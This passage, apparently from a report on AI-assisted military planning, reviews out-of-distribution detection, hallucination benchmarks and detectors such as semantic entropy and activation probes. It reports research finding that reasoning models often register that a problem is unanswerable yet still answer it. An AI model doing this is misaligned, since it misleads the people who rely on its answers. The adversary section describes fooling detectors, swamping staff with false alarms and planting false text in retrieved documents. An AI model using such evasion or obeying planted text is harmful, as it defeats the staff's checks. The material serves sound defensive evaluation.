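They instead averaged the model's internal numbers over all the tokens of a text to get a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of the tuning data. They also tried a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text. The subtraction removes differences from text in general, leaving those specific to the tuning data. The table gives the AUROC for some of their test sets, including two for a translation model trained on a standard collection of English and French sentences.

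| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity of the output | Distance of the input | Relative distance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Chat conversations | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical text (translation) | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Legal text (translation) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

No method recognised the legal text as unlike the training data. The text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it well, so the failure to flag it did no harm.

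An input from a new source doesn't always lead to a bad answer, so a tool that refused everything unfamiliar would often refuse inputs it could handle well. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested selective generation, in which the tool answers when it predicts good output and abstains otherwise. Human raters scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well each automatic score matched the raters' ranking, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 perfect agreement. Perplexity reached 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on the chats. Over all the texts together, perplexity reached 0.30, the relative distance of the output 0.39, and the sum of their percentile ranks 0.42. When the researchers dropped the outputs that this sum ranked worst, chats and Reddit stories went first. A staff could do the same with summaries of patrol reports and have a person write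 the ones the tool drops. The ranking is still rough, so some bad summaries would get through.

More recent work has not settled which score is best. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found, with a mean AUROC of 0.78 against 0.68 over five sets of unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD*'s own method, which replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted one, reached 0.87, but its mean FPR95 was still 56 per cent. The two papers differ in the type of model, in what counts as familiar, and in whether perplexity refers to the input or the output. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so a headquarters would have to compare the scores on its own documents.

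*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) extends both scores to whole conversations. It adds an ensemble, a group of separately trained safety classifiers whose disagreement also serves as a warning. Hallucination detectors such as semantic entropy examine the model's answers instead of its inputs. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts out-of-distribution methods to detect hallucinations, while noting that the two tasks differ in scale and mechanism.

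### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They call detection learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve as the number of training examples grows.

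One obstacle is that inputs like the training data and inputs unlike it can overlap. A river could be two metres above average on a wet but ordinary night or in the first hours of a flood. The best cut-off for flagging a flood depends on how common floods are and how high they rise, and records of ordinary nights contain no information about either. A cut-off that suits one kind of flood will be wrong for another, and more records of ordinary nights won't solve this.

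The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. In that case, for fully connected neural networks, a common type, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper also proves that if there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule is close to the best against all the possible unfamiliar inputs at once. Detection is also learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

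Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic, because detectors often do reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution. Enough examples will still bring the error as low as desired, but a staff cannot know in advance how many nights of records that will take. They also disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that detection can be impossible even under this weaker definition when the two groups do not overlap.

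Reliable detection becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known to differ by some minimum amount. Suppose every dangerous river height differs by more than half a metre from every height that could occur on an ordinary night. The staff can then accept any height within half a metre of one recorded on an ordinary night and flag everything else. This rule never passes a dangerous height, and its false alarms become rarer as records accumulate. If the ordinary heights also lie within a range of known size, the staff can work out in advance how many records they need. The guarantee depends on the gap existing, however, and the staff can't tell from the records whether it does, so someone who knows the road has to say at what height it goes under water.

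### Unusual is not the same as unfamiliar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance, softmax and energy scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance score measures whether the input has unusual features, and a softmax or energy score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give.

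In their simplest experiment, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier could tell cats from trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A recogniser trained to tell bridges from buildings and trucks could likewise fail to separate a floating bridge from the bridges in its training data.

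A classifier's uncertainty about labels is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A photograph from the training source that shows several objects has several defensible labels, so the classifier is unsure even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such pictures with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. A classifier can also be sure about something it has never seen. Across 14 image models, checks based on the logits let through more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to pass 95 per cent of familiar ones. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96 per cent accurate on its own data, but over 90 per cent of the examples from two similar collections were let through as familiar.

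Larger models reduce these errors but don't remove them. Li and colleagues looked for the best result that any feature-based score could achieve by training a separate program on familiar examples and also on unfamiliar ones, which a real detector never has. Even with a very large image model pretrained on internet data, this program fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. The practical scores did worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features, and the relevant features differed between kinds of unfamiliar image.

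A perfect model of ordinary data would not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve centred on 2. Suppose these are river heights on ordinary nights and on flood nights. A detector that knows the ordinary curve exactly treats a very low river as just as suspicious as a very high one, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A rule that treats higher water as more suspicious reaches 0.92. It does better because it uses the fact that floods raise rivers, which records of ordinary nights do not contain.

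One answer to this critique is that users mainly want to know whether the tool will err, not where an input came from, and uncertainty about labels does help predict errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score separated a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.97 on three sets of images. Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would be better served by a model that copes with mild covariate shifts than by one that flags them. They found that training a model to be unsure about outliers cut its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10 per cent.

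Some methods already come closer to measuring what matters on Li and colleagues' account, which is how probable an input is under the unfamiliar source compared with the familiar one. The relative distance of Ren and colleagues roughly estimates such a ratio, using general web text to represent everything unfamiliar. It improved detection in most of their tests, but its failure on legal text shows that it depends on how well the web text represents the unfamiliar inputs that turn up. Li and colleagues' critique is therefore strongest for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data and for detectors built without any knowledge of what might go wrong. A planning staff usually has some such knowledge, and can write direct checks for high water, snow or a new type of bridge.

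### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Benchmarks draw unfamiliar inputs from fixed collections and report an average, but an enemy who wants to deceive the tool can look for inputs that pass. In Liu and colleagues' test, the energy score failed to flag 8 per cent of images from one collection of scenes but 53 per cent of images of textures. The average across all the collections, 33 per cent, is a poor guide to how the detector would perform against an enemy who has discovered that textures pass and can paint or cover vehicles to match. An enemy with access to the detector, or to a similar one, can also test disguises beforehand and use only those that pass.

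Deception weakens the theoretical guarantees in the same way. Garov and Chaudhuri's rule needs a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an opponent who uses deception tries to close it. A good decoy of a fuel truck looks like a fuel truck, and a false radio report follows the usual format. Such inputs lie in the overlap that causes problems for detection in Fang and colleagues' theorem. An opponent can therefore create the conditions in which the theorem applies, although the theorem itself does not deal with opponents.

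*Trust The Typical* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It describes adversarial prompts, texts written to make a language model misbehave, as out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. This is plausible for strings of odd symbols, but a well-written lie about a bridge is natural language and need not be out-of-distribution. An opponent can also send many harmless but strange inputs until the staff raise the threshold or stop reading the flags.

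### Why a stale record passes

The entry for the demolished Mill Bridge escapes all these scores for a simpler reason. Suppose the bridges in the database have an average weight limit of 50 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15, and an average length of 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 20. Mill Bridge is listed with a limit of 55 tonnes and a length of 50 metres. If the two features vary independently, its squared distance from the average is

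(5/15)² + (−10/20)² = 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36

The threshold for two such features is about 6, so the record is near the centre of the data. Its score was the same the day before the demolition, because the score depends only on the record, the model and the training data, and the demolition changed none of these.

The same holds for any score. According to *FEVER-OOD* (2024), the goal of detection is to find inputs that have a low probability under the training distribution. If demolished bridges were a random sample of the bridges in the database, their entries would have the same distribution as the others, and every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5. With more features, typical records may not lie near the centre. In *Trust The Typical*, the embeddings of 10,000 harmless texts, each a list of 1,024 numbers, lay in a thin shell at some distance from their average. In a similar shell of database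 records, a stale record would lie among the accurate ones.

A correct update can look more unusual than the stale entry it replaces. If an engineer correctly sets the weight limit of Mill Bridge to zero, the squared distance rises to about 11.4 and the detector flags the new entry. A staff that automatically deleted flagged records or restored their previous values would undo the correction.

Adding the date of the last inspection as a feature helps a little, because a detector can then flag unusually old entries. But if most entries are several years old, a year-old entry for a demolished bridge will not stand out, and a record can become false an hour after an inspection. A program could also compare the entry with a recent satellite picture and flag a disagreement, but this works only if the picture was taken after the crossing changed.

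## Laboratory tests: how often models hallucinate and how well detectors catch it

Researchers measure hallucination with two main kinds of test. In a recall test, the model answers factual questions without documents or a search tool. In a faithfulness test, researchers give the model a document and check whether its answer goes beyond what the document supports. A planning tool that uses retrieval can fail in both ways, by recalling facts wrongly or by adding claims that its retrieved documents don't support.

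### Tests of recall

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, the test on which Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) chose questions with short answers because a long answer can contain dozens of claims and is hard to grade. They made the questions difficult enough that GPT-4o and Claude, then leading models, got fewer than half right. They left open whether a model that does well on these questions also makes fewer false statements in long texts, which planning staffs mostly want.

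Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so a model could lose a point for a correct reply. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original.

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program drafts the questions from authoritative publications and drops those that are ambiguous or depend on one particular source. It also tries the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set is hard. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. A second language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unanswered. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place,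 it counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

Two formulas summarise the results:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here c, i and p are the numbers of correct, incorrect and partially correct answers, and a is the number of questions on which the model abstained. The net score subtracts one point for each incorrect answer, as in the scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend for a confidence threshold of 0.5.

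The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out the questions the model got right, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had one of the better rates in November 2025, at 26 per cent. But it got only 16 per cent of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of the rest, or about 22 per cent of all the questions, so its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones.

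The table shows results from several dates. Artificial Analysis published some of these figures, and the rest are approximations calculated from the formulas. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the last two rows are not comparable with the others.

| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
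|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

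Models have improved quickly. A program that declined every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025 scored higher, the best at 4.8. By late April 2026 the best score on the same version of the test was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis. By early September it was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to a later edition of the leaderboard.

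Much of the difference between current models comes from how often they decline to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A staff that asked each model 200 questions of this difficulty could expect about 44 wrong answers from Fable and nine from Carbon, but also about 19 more right answers from Fable.

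A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4 per cent, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it can reach such a rate only by declining most of them.

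Models sometimes do well on a test because they saw its questions in training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the others private, so scores on the two groups can be compared to check for this. Across 86 models, net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publishing the questions has probably not inflated the results.

These rates come from hard questions in civilian fields and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary reply is wrong. Developers' own figures tend to be much lower, but they can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for the model and 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI changed these figures to 2 and 9.4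 per cent within hours, then changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model and set-up. A variation of two points is about half of Astra's 4.2 per cent rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, contains barely any details of the test and omits even the number of questions.

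### Questions that have no good answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a right answer, but some questions from a planning staff do not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. "When should the convoy cross Mill Bridge?" has a false premise if the bridge is gone, and "How long will the crossing take?" lacks a detail if nobody has said which bridge.

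In a test of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training a model to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most directly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but still give one. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between internal signals and answers in the ten open models they studied.

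General ability is also a poor guide to how readily a model abstains on recall tests. In November 2025 Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with modest scores on general tests, had a better net score on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer reasoning model. A headquarters that picks a model by its general ability ranking could therefore end up with one that guesses more.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models decline far more often on AA-Omniscience. This progress may not carry over to false premises, because the model then has to reject something the user has stated as fact, as in the question about Mill Bridge. For a question about coal coke, it only has to detect that it lacks a number. A staff could test this with little effort by asking the tool some questions about nonexistent bridges before putting it to use.

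### Faithfulness to a supplied document

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) treats recall as one of four abilities, alongside answering with a search tool, answering questions about an image, and writing answers that stay within a given document. The document test grew out of the benchmark in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025). It asks for long answers and requires the model to fulfil the user's request as well as stay within the document. Otherwise, a model could get full marks for faithfulness by copying out one sentence.

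Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a simpler test with more recent published rates. Vectara says that each model summarises a set of articles that the company keeps private. A detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In May 2026 the rate was 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to a copy of the results on the website CodingFleet (2026). The detector considered something in these summaries unsupported, although the models had been given the full articles.

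These figures are second-hand and cover models that newer ones have since replaced, and the detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged five of every hundred faithful summaries, it would add nearly five percentage points to each model's measured hallucination rate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe Vectara's work in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They say they developed a second approach because of the limitations of current detectors, and report that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when they have relevant documents.

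### What retrieval improves

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, lists three benefits of retrieval: fewer unsupported claims, claims that a reader can trace to a source, and safer refusals when no source contains the answer. All three would help a planning staff. For example, an officer who sees that a weight limit came from the bridge database can look up the entry and its date, which is impossible for a number the model recalled from training.

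Retrieval still depends partly on the model's own knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must interpret the context and acronyms in a question correctly to search efficiently. Military messages are full of acronyms, some with several meanings. A model that expands one wrongly will search for the wrong thing and may then faithfully summarize an irrelevant record.

A faithfulness test also does not check whether the document is true. If the database lists Mill Bridge with a limit of 55 tonnes but the bridge is gone, a model that answers "55 tonnes" passes, while one that replies that the bridge is gone fails because nothing in the document supports the claim. A model can also pass by repeating false text that an opponent has planted in the documents. A better score therefore means fewer invented bridges, but the tests do not measure how many of the listed bridges still stand.

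### Semantic entropy: asking the same question ten times

Benchmark rates help a staff choose a model, but they do not show which sentences in a particular plan are false. Hallucination detectors are meant to find those sentences. One approach, semantic entropy, relies on the fact that a model without a firm basis for an answer often gives different answers when asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score in three steps.

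First, the program asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. The answers can differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Next, it sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a language model makes that judgement. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

In the simplest version, p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Another version uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but commercial models do not always provide these, and counting answers works about as well.

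Suppose the question is how much weight Mill Bridge can carry. Five of the ten answers mean 40 tonnes, in various wordings such as "forty tonnes" and "The limit is 40 t". Three mean 50 tonnes and two mean 60. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten answers meant 40 tonnes, the entropy would be 0, and if each gave a different weight, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. The program groups answers by meaning because ten different wordings of "40 tonnes" would otherwise also give 2.30.

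The grouping can be too strict. In one example from the paper, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The program put them in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty. A planning tool that wrote "at 02:10" in one answer and "shortly after two" in another could set off the same false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems). They withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping reached 0.69, and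 asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.70.

They also trained a classifier on examples to recognise wrong answers. It scored 0.69, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this weakness because it needs no training examples. This is useful in war, when a staff may have no labelled examples of the situation it faces.

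Long texts take more work to check. The researchers broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program compared these answers with the original claim. The method beat simpler checks on the biographies as well, but a plan with 200 claims would need at least 600 extra answers.

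Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. If a model has learned a false weight limit from its training text, or retrieved one from a database, it may repeat that limit ten times. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times.

### Probes: reading the model's activations

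Semantic entropy needs extra answers because it looks only at what the model writes. A probe looks at the numbers inside the model, its activations, while it writes. The simplest kind computes, for every token,

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. The calculation takes almost no time, so the tool can mark a doubtful name as it appears on the screen.

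The weights have to come from labelled examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for long answers full of names, dates, places and citations, which they call entities. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers used about 25,000 labelled answers to train probes for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds small adjustable parts to the model. The table gives the AUROC for the larger model.

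| Test material | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include the medical or mathematical material, so the probes coped with some distribution shift. Semantic entropy did worst on long answers, which most resemble a plan. Probes trained only on short answers also lost about 0.10 AUROC on long ones. A supplier who reports a detector's score on trivia questions is therefore probably overstating how well it would do on an operation order.

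An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold where the best probes wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the supported entities in long text, they caught about 70 per cent of the hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to interrupt the model and replace doubtful answers with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. The interruptions made the remaining answers more reliable, but when they cut hallucinations meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

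Some errors are also outside the probes' scope, because the training labels concern entities. If a plan sends a real brigade over a real bridge on the wrong road, only the relation between the entities is false. The researchers also did not train the probes to detect contradictions between an answer and a supplied document.

Suppliers of commercial models rarely let customers see the activations, but a probe on one model can be used to check text from another. When Obeso and colleagues passed text from one open model through a second model with its own probe, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A headquarters could check a commercial model's plan this way, but it would have to run a second model. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model had not learned some of the facts in it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language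 Models* (2025) replaces the simple formula with a small neural network and reports better detection.

### Checking claims against sources

Other detectors, such as SAFE and FActScore, split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each, and ask a language model whether the evidence supports the claim. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches. This is too slow and expensive to do while a model is writing, but it may be acceptable for a plan that a staff has hours to prepare.

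To test their own labelling program, which is a check of this kind, the researchers paraphrased 100 Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors. The program found 729 of them, or 80.6 per cent, and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the entities the researchers had not changed. In a separate check of 50 labels, a person who searched the web agreed with the program on 84 per cent. The probes learned from these labels, so mistakes in the labels limit both how good the probes can become and how accurately anyone can measure them.

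This program could search the whole web, and its material came from an encyclopedia. A military network holds fewer documents on a given farm bridge, perhaps only the entry the planning tool has already used. Checking the plan against that entry would show only whether the model copied it correctly. A useful check needs an independent source, such as a recent engineer report.

### Errors made with confidence

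Semantic entropy relies on models being uncertain when they are wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. They began with questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction, written either as a child asking for help with a school project or as a scene in which two students take a test. Some of the answers were now wrong. They measured the model's certainty in these wrong answers by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy.

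The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters on questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Post-training made this worse. In the base version of Mistral, about 20 per cent of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the version tuned to follow instructions, about 20 per cent had a probability of at least 0.9.

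For Mistral on trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random selections of errors, so they were not just noise. All the models were small by current standards. The percentages apply only to errors on questions that the model could answer, so they exclude cases where a model has learned something false and is sure of it. Sampling would also miss those cases.

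Rewording a request may reveal some errors that repeating it does not. The full sets of wrong answers under the two introductions overlapped by only 30 to 50 per cent, so models got many questions wrong in one setting but right in the other. A staff could put the same question to the tool in two differently worded requests and look for disagreements. This would miss some errors, since some of the confident ones appeared in both settings.

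Giving a model correct information does not always fix its answer either. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes ordinary hallucinations from delusions, which are false answers given with unusually high confidence, and reports that delusions persist when the model receives evidence against them. If this holds for planning tools, a tool could retrieve the correct record for a bridge and still give the wrong limit.

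### Scores that depend on the grader

To measure how well a detector works, researchers have to know which answers were wrong. Many have used ROUGE, a program that compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer and treats a low overlap as an error. If the reference is "The limit is 40 tonnes", the wrong answer "The limit is 50 tonnes" passes because it shares four of the five words, while the correct answer "Forty" fails because it shares none.

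Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model grader disagreed. The language model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then used the language model to regrade answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions, and measured several detectors again.

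The original grading had made some of the detectors look much better than they were. The largest fall after regrading was for perplexity, whose AUROC with Mistral on Google search questions went from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31 per cent from the original score. The paper gives 45.9 per cent because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy changed less. Its average over the three question sets rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral, so the regraded results are not far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported.

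Length explains part of the inflation. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and ROUGE gave a failing score to answers of more than 100 tokens whether or not they were true. A detector that responded mainly to length therefore agreed well with ROUGE. Length alone was also a surprisingly good detector. With Mistral, the average length of the ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 under the language-model grader, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. With Llama, the gap was wider, at 0.72 compared with 0.77.

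Length is unlikely to work as well on military orders, because templates largely fix how long each paragraph is. The language-model grader's verdicts also differed from people's on some answers, and the study counted refusals as hallucinations, which penalises caution. A buyer who sees a detector's AUROC should ask who or what decided which answers were wrong, and how well a simple measure such as length did on the same data.

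### From a detector's score to a plan

As with the search for unfamiliar photographs, most flags can be false alarms when false claims are rare. Suppose a plan contains 200 factual claims, of which 10 are false, and a detector catches 80 per cent of false claims but wrongly flags 20 per cent of true ones. It flags 8 of the 10 false claims and misses 2. It also flags 38 of the 190 true claims, so only about one in six of its 46 flags is right.

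The next table compares this detector with two based on the results of Obeso and colleagues, assuming those two would do as well on a plan as in the laboratory.

| Detector | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Total flags | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (80% caught, 20% wrongly flagged) | 8 | 38 | 46 | 2 |
| Web check (80.6% and 15.8%) | 8 | 30 | 38 | 2 |
| Best probes (about 70% and 10%) | 7 | 19 | 26 | 3 |

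The detector in the example does help. One claim in 20 is false without it, compared with one in 77 among the 154 claims it leaves unflagged. But someone has to examine the 46 flagged claims to get this benefit, and may stop looking closely after a long run of false alarms.

When a language model makes fewer errors, the plans are safer, but a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms. If only 2 of the 200 claims are false, the same detector flags about 41 claims, and on average fewer than 2 of those are false. The staff have almost as much checking to do and find far fewer errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more of the remaining errors.

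A detector based on sampling is most likely to miss errors that a model repeats consistently, and the error about the demolished Mill Bridge may be one of these. A staff should therefore not rely on the flags alone to choose what to check. If a dozen of the 200 claims concern crossings or unit positions, the staff can check all of them against recent images or reports, whether or not the detector has flagged them.

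## Planning experiments: unfamiliar problems and simulated military tasks

A plan can fail even when every fact in it is true, because each step has to be possible when someone carries it out. Some experiments test this with puzzles whose solutions a program can check. Others have a language model command forces or advise a government during a crisis in a simulation. Researchers can also reword a problem, lengthen it or make it impossible to solve, to see how a model performs on problems unlike those in its training text.

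### Checking a plan step by step

A formal planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The initial state lists every fact that is true at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If S is the set of true facts before action a, the set afterwards is

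S′ = (S − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true. A plan is valid if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program called a validator then follows the plan one action at a time and rejects it if a precondition fails. The standard validator is called VAL.

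Suppose the fuel convoy must cross two streams and has one portable bridge, which an engineer vehicle carries. The possible actions are to lay the bridge over a stream, to cross, and to recover the bridge from the far side. A language model proposes four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lay the bridge over the first stream | Convoy at the first stream, bridge on the vehicle | Both hold. The bridge is now over the first stream |
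| 2. Cross the first stream | Convoy at the first stream, bridge over it | Both hold. The convoy is now at the second stream |
| 3. Lay the bridge over the second stream | Convoy at the second stream, bridge on the vehicle | Fails, because the bridge is still over the first stream |
| 4. Cross the second stream | Convoy at the second stream, bridge over it | Not reached |

The plan fails because step 1 takes the bridge off the vehicle and no later step puts it back. It would be valid if the convoy recovered the bridge between steps 2 and 3. Checking the plan's names against a database would not catch this error, because none of the bridges or units in it are invented.

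### Familiar puzzles under strange names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of test to language models. Its main set has 600 problems from Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. A "Mystery" version keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and its preconditions (the block has nothing on top, it is on the table, the hand is empty) become "province", "planet" and "harmony". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meaning of the words.

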